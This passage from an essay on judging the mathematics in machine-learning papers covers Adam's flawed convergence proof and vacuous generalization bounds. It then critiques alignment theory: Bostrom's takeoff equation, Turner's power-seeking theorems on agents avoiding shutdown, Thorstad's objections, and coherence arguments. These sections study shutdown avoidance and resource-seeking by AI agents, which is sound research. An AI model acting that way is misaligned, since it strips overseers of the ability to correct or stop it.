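If the hidden constant were 1, a dataset of 1,000 batches would require $\beta_2$ to be within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, whereas the default is $10^{-3}$ away. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the power of $n$ is tight, and the theorem probably guarantees nothing at the settings people use. Its practical consequence is that $\beta_2$ should go up when batches are small. Zhang and colleagues cite several groups who found that this improves language model training, including one that found it essential. A theorem that may guarantee nothing at practical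 settings can therefore still pass Lipton and Steinhardt's test, provided the paper presents it as a guide to the direction of an effect.

Practice hardly changed after the counterexample. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest $v_t$ so far and does have a regret guarantee, but Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still appears to be more widely used. The developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, values for which Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail. We would expect this if practitioners had adopted Adam for its experimental results rather than its theorem.

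The error misled people who wanted to build on the theory. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restates the guarantee as its first theorem, titled "Adam has no-regret". A lecture note, *Machine Learning* (2025), still says Adam has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, seven years after the counterexample.

### One bound with two sets of numbers

Machine learning papers often include a generalization bound, a limit on how far a model's measured error rate can be from its error rate on new data. A simple one takes two lines to derive. For a single model chosen in advance and tested on $n$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability of a gap larger than $t$ at no more than $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With $N$ candidate models, the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most $N$ times that. Setting the total equal to a failure probability $d$ and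 solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-d$. Take $d = 0.05$ throughout.

Suppose a team compares 100 models on 10,000 held-out examples. Then $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$, so the gap is at most $\sqrt{8.3/20{,}000} \approx 0.02$. If a model gets 10% of the examples wrong, its true error rate is between about 8% and 12%. The bound holds for all 100 models at once, so the team can pick the best one after seeing the results. But if two models differ by only one percentage point, the team can't use the bound to claim that one is better, because that claim would need a difference of about four points.

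Now suppose that authors apply the same formula to training a network with a billion 16-bit parameters on a million examples. Training could end at any setting of the parameters, so $N$ has to count them all. That makes $N = 2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ and $\ln N \approx 1.1 \times 10^{10}$, and the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1 \times 10^{10}}{2 \times 10^6}} \approx 74$$

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 74 on the generalization gap is vacuous. Lowering it to 0.02 would take about 14 trillion examples. The proof is still sound, and the authors could truthfully write that they had bounded the generalization error of a billion-parameter network. If they reported only that the gap is $O(\sqrt{(\ln N)/n})$, many readers would never notice that the bound is vacuous.

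We can still get a useful guarantee for the same network by testing it on fresh examples after training. There is then only one model to test, so $N = 1$, and 10,000 examples give a gap of at most 0.014. This test measures how well the finished network does, but it doesn't explain why training on a million examples produced a network that works on new ones, which is what generalization bounds are usually meant to explain.

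### Writing up the mathematics that stays

Lipton and Steinhardt recommend *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012) as a model of good exposition. It is a long paper on causal inference by researchers working on the ads in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The engine estimates how likely users are to click each ad, and the paper opens with the practical question of whether it would help to let the estimate for the second ad on the page depend on the estimate for the first.

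Before any causal theory, Bottou and colleagues show a medical example. One treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and another in 78%, yet the second did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the first treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. Then comes the same puzzle in Bing's own data, as click rates on the second ad:

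| | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ad's estimate low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| First ad's estimate high | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, users click the second ad more when the first has a high estimate, but within each column they click it less. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every ad. Readers see this example before the theory, so they know what they need the theory for. The symbols $q_1$ and $q_2$ stand for the two estimates, which the engine had already computed, so the words, symbols and data are tightly linked, as Romer wants. The paper states the conditions under which its methods are valid, gives confidence intervals, and puts material for readers with particular backgrounds in appendices.

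For advice on writing sentences, Lipton and Steinhardt refer authors to *Mathematical Writing*. Knuth and colleagues advise authors to define every variable, at least informally, where it first appears, and to motivate what comes next. They also observe that many readers skim the formulas on a first reading, so the prose should still flow when "blah" replaces all but the simplest ones. Reading a draft this way is also a quick check for mathiness, because mostly informal claims remain, and the author can ask which formula, if any, supports each one.

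Another of their rules, to state things twice in complementary ways, is good advice for definitions, but an informal restatement of a theorem is often stronger than the theorem. People remember and repeat "Adam converges" more easily than a statement with six assumptions. Authors can avoid this by keeping the most doubtful assumption in the short version, as in "Adam converges on convex problems".

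A paper can be well written and include a completed NeurIPS checklist, yet still contain irrelevant mathematics. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to an item as long as they give a reason. Authors could honestly answer "yes" to the items on claims and theory for a paper with a spurious theorem, if its experiments support its claims and it states the theorem's assumptions and proof in full. The item on limitations is more useful because it covers what happens when assumptions fail. NeurIPS also promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Authors have reason to worry about being penalised, since a hostile reviewer could use a candid table like the one for Adam against them.

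### Whether strict standards slow research down

Readers of early drafts of "Troubling Trends" objected that a faster, messier process might produce more progress. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, which takes many rough steps and tends to reach a good solution sooner than a method that computes each step exactly. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that there are such cases. The breakthrough paper on classifying ImageNet images combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive that waiting for separate tests might not have been worthwhile. They also accept that high standards can keep out original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and can slow publication, as in economics, where a single paper can take years to publish.

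The objection applies more to extra experiments than to the procedure above. Authors save time by deleting a theorem that supports nothing, or by not proving it at all. Labelling a statement as a conjecture takes one word and lets an author publish an idea they are far from proving. The procedure mainly hurts authors who have proved a theorem under unrealistic assumptions and hope it is a first step. A reviewer who applies the procedure mechanically might tell them to cut the theorem, when it would be enough to state how the assumptions differ from practice and claim no more than the theorem supports. NeurIPS now has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, although it sets a high bar for originality and still expects strong support for the claims.

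Lipton and Steinhardt reply that meeting their standards often takes only a few days of experiments and more careful writing, and that they have almost always found the effort worthwhile. They call the standards "strong heuristics rather than unbreakable rules" and say that authors who can't share an idea without breaking them should share it anyway.

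## How the test applies to alignment theory

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, including systems that nobody has built yet. When the Adam theorem turned out to be false, it mattered little to practitioners, because they could train networks and see that the method worked. A theorist who claims that some future system would resist being switched off can't run that system. If the theorem doesn't support the claim, no failed experiment will reveal the problem, and readers have to find it themselves. Experiments on current models help only if later systems resemble them, which is another informal claim.

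### Bostrom's equation

Lipton and Steinhardt take one of their examples from this field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how quickly a machine might become more intelligent once it is roughly as capable as a person. In a passage headed Box 4, he writes the growth of its intelligence $I$ as the optimization power $O$ applied to improving it (roughly, skilled effort) divided by its recalcitrance $R$ (how hard it is to improve):

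$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If the machine does most of the work itself, $O$ rises with $I$. If $O = cI$ and $R$ is constant, then $I = I_0e^{ct/R}$, so $I$ grows exponentially.

Lipton and Steinhardt discuss the equation under "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that combine several meanings. They object that it treats intelligence and optimization power as quantities on a one-dimensional scale. They don't call this mathiness, but their objection is close to Romer's complaint that "location" is a symbol with no unit of measurement.

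The missing unit matters here. If we measure intelligence by $J = \ln I$ instead, machines keep the same ranking, but $J$ grows by a fixed $c/R$ per year, so the explosion becomes a straight line. Readers can't learn anything about the world from either curve until somebody specifies what a machine can do with one more unit of intelligence. The equation is still useful for sorting scenarios because it separates the effort going into a machine from the difficulty of improving it.

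### The power-seeking theorems

Bostrom (2012) also argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to make part of this thesis precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

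Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left branch leads to one outcome, shutdown, and the right branch leads to three others. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, and only the reward there matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best outcome is on the right three times in four. Shutdown is usually not the best outcome because it is only one of the four, and we haven't assumed that the agent wants to survive.

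The theorems rest on counting rearrangements of rewards, not on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 on the right. Turner and colleagues define an inequality as holding for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements satisfy the strict inequality as satisfy its reverse.

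The main theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns policies that maximize long-run average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the sets meet a condition on overlap, such policies tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is often modelled as a single state that the agent can never leave, so these policies tend to avoid it when the agent could settle in several other states. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's actual score.

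Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, $\gamma$ is the weight it puts on later rewards, and the average is over reward functions. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. At the fork, with rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ close to 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2 and the right branch has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the best of three draws.

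Optimal agents don't always move towards more power, even in this sense. Turner first described his results as showing that agents tend to seek states with more control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he withdrew that wording because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", though he thought there was a good chance that the general theorem was true. The published paper includes a counterexample. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to more outcomes, but going through it is a less direct route for most goals.

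### From optimal policies to trained AI

People who read the result as "trained AI will seek power" have to add several claims of their own.

| What the theorems cover | What the reading adds |
|---|---|
| Policies that are optimal by definition | Training produces systems that pursue the reward as their goal |
| Exact optimality in a finite, fully observed world | Real systems come close enough to show the same tendency |
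| Every rearrangement of the rewards, counted equally | The goals that training produces are spread out in roughly the same way |
| Ability to achieve many goals inside the model | Control over people |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They note that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They also say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

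Their discussion section is less precise in one place, where they write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This drops the qualification about most rearrangements and turns a result about avoiding a state in a model into a claim about acting against people. In the next sentence they extrapolate to agents that accumulate resources at others' expense, but they label that a conjecture.

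The theorems do support the narrower claim that an agent without human instincts can still do better by avoiding shutdown. The fork is enough to show this, and it rebuts some critics' argument that fears of power-seeking come from imagining machines with human instincts. If Turner and colleagues had made this their only headline claim, their paper would easily pass the deletion test from the procedure above.

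In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later closed one of the gaps by replacing optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the system's choices to other outcomes. If the agent at the fork picks the best outcome only 70% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, it goes right 92.5% of the time when the best outcome is on the right and 22.5% when it is on the left. This agent is far from optimal, but it is still more likely to go right than left in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

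The new theorems still count parameter settings, so they don't show which settings developers will choose or what goals training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli do suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, and that training at scale would therefore produce power-seeking for most settings of the reward function. They introduce this with "Here is some speculation", so readers know that these claims aren't part of the theorem.

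### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of what arguments for existential risk need. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

1. Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

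Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for existential risk need the third claim. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad finds no detailed argument from those results to disempowerment.

Thorstad also objects to the way they count. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of the four acts, helping ranks best in only a quarter of the arrangements. Nobody would conclude from this that a moderately decent person is likely to harm her. The count matters only if something like a shuffle determines what the person values, so Thorstad asks for an argument that designers have that little control over what AI systems value.

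Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. Once the agent enters, it can move around but never leave. Suppose the left branch of our fork has nine such states, in any of which the agent can settle. Only three of the twelve possible outcomes are then on the right, so the share of arrangements that favour the right branch falls from 3/4 to 1/4. He presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would be drawn into Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

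I think the first half of the dilemma deserves the most emphasis, because real goals ignore most differences between states, and a modeller can represent the same harmless result as one state or nine.

 The second half is weaker, because a count of reward functions doesn't show that any particular trained agent would go in.

Thorstad finds a similar gap in an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015). They divide the universe into regions and prove that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so lets the agent gain more elsewhere. In their toy example, the agent gives each region a numerical weight, and humanity does badly if its region has a low weight. But the theorem does not imply that the weight is low, and if designers set it high, the agent moves resources towards humanity under the same mathematics.

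Thorstad's own informal argument also has a weakly supported step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether as a superintelligent computer it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that models understand such instructions better than a crude reward-maximizer would, but weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

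Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He formalizes the thesis in decision theory and concludes that it contains at least an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Much of this work assumes agents that maximize something. This assumption is often justified by saying that "coherence theorems" show that capable agents must maximize expected utility, because any other agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another strategy it could have followed. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this about agents that don't maximize expected utility.

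The best-known candidate is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They consider an agent's preferences over gambles and assume four axioms. One is completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The others are transitivity, continuity and independence. If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)]$$

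Dominated strategies appear nowhere in this theorem. We need a separate argument to show that an agent loses something by violating an axiom. The usual one is a "money pump", a series of trades in which the agent accepts each trade and ends up poorer.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome plus $10 to a week in Rome, but has no preference between either of these and a week in Oslo. It could swap Rome plus $10 for Oslo, then Oslo for plain Rome, and end up $10 worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses plain Rome because it has already given up Rome plus $10. The rule prevents the loss without completing the agent's preferences, but it makes the agent's choices depend on what it did before.

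John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such agents often have a reason to complete their preferences. Suppose the agent is a committee of two members, each with a veto, and two proposals are equally likely to come up. One raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and the other does the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes either proposal, so neither passes. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever comes up, each has an expected gain of 1, and the committee will act as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities.

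Part of the disagreement is over words, since some people use "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem plus the money-pump arguments for its axioms. The substantive question is whether a trained system would make commitments like the committee's. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason why it might, but their reason is a claim about how agents develop, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover.

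Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, a theorist has to say what kind of thing its utility depends on before predicting that it will seek resources or resist shutdown. Otherwise the assumption is compatible with any behavior, because whatever the agent does maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other.

### The case for formal work

Deep learning advanced with fairly little theory because failed training runs do little harm. The case for theorems is strongest where failure might be catastrophic, or where capabilities might jump before researchers can learn from weaker systems. A good theorem could apply to untested cases, including larger systems, unfamiliar situations and successors that the first system builds. This advantage shrinks if progress is gradual and researchers can run many tests. It also depends on the theorem's assumptions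 being true of the real system, so this argument for theorems makes any gap between the assumptions and the system more important.

Precision also helps critics. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is hard to refute. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had defined "most" exactly. Precise definitions can also expose an author's unnoticed assumptions, as when Turner found that his first description went beyond his results.

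Another defence is that critics mistake the kind of knowledge the power-seeking theorems offer. The simplex algorithm, a method for solving linear optimization problems, provides an analogy. Its standard versions are extremely slow on some specially constructed problems but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that a little random noise makes the hard problems easy, so the hard problems are rare and surrounded by easy ones. On this view, the theorems show that goals that don't reward power-seeking are similarly isolated, so designers will struggle to hit one.

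Spielman and Teng add small amounts of noise, while Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards, however drastic. Suppose designers give shutdown a reward of 10 and the other three outcomes 5, 2 and 1. If errors shift each reward by at most 1, shutdown always remains the best outcome. Across all rearrangements of the rewards, it is best in only a quarter of them. To show that safe goals are hard to achieve, a theorist would need to know what kinds of errors design and training actually introduce.

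Formal work also has few readers who can check it. In *Does anyone's full-time job include reading and understanding…*, a forum user asked whether anybody keeps up with all the promising mathematical research on alignment. The user doubted that anyone still followed the whole field, and mentioned that one researcher had described another's work and the second had called the description inaccurate. One commenter's impression was that adding "mathematical gloss" to ideas from machine learning and psychology is more often confusing than enlightening. The small readership makes it more important for authors to state the links themselves.

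### An agenda that separates its problems from its hopes

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a good example of how to do this. In it, an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, describes a "hoped-for pipeline". ARC would look for structure as it forms during a model's training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. He says frankly how far each part has got.

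| Part of the plan | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights | A stated principle, and an algorithm that beats sampling on random networks of a simple type |
| Finding and using structure in trained networks | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | Definite technical questions, but little work so far |
| Choosing what to align the system to | Little recent work; in his view the most neglected part |
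| Detecting good results produced for the wrong reasons | No well-defined conjecture |

The first row rests on the Matching Sampling Principle, which holds that every network design has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Trained networks aren't random, which is an obvious assumption gap. The second row is ARC's plan for closing it.

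He illustrates the idea with whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and gives 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic method starts by assuming that scores are balanced and unrelated, so it estimates that the unchecked scores add up to zero and gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and the second estimate is much better.

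The author says plainly that this could go badly wrong if the assumptions are false. But he is a little loose in one footnote, where he says that the lack of correlation is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis limits how large the total of the scores can get. We would expect such a limit if the scores were uncorrelated, but it doesn't prove that they are.

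A larger problem is that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", a word in the principle itself, so the principle isn't yet a fully formal claim. The author admits this and offers a working rule instead, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. He also says that working out simple examples of structure would be a big win for the agenda, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".
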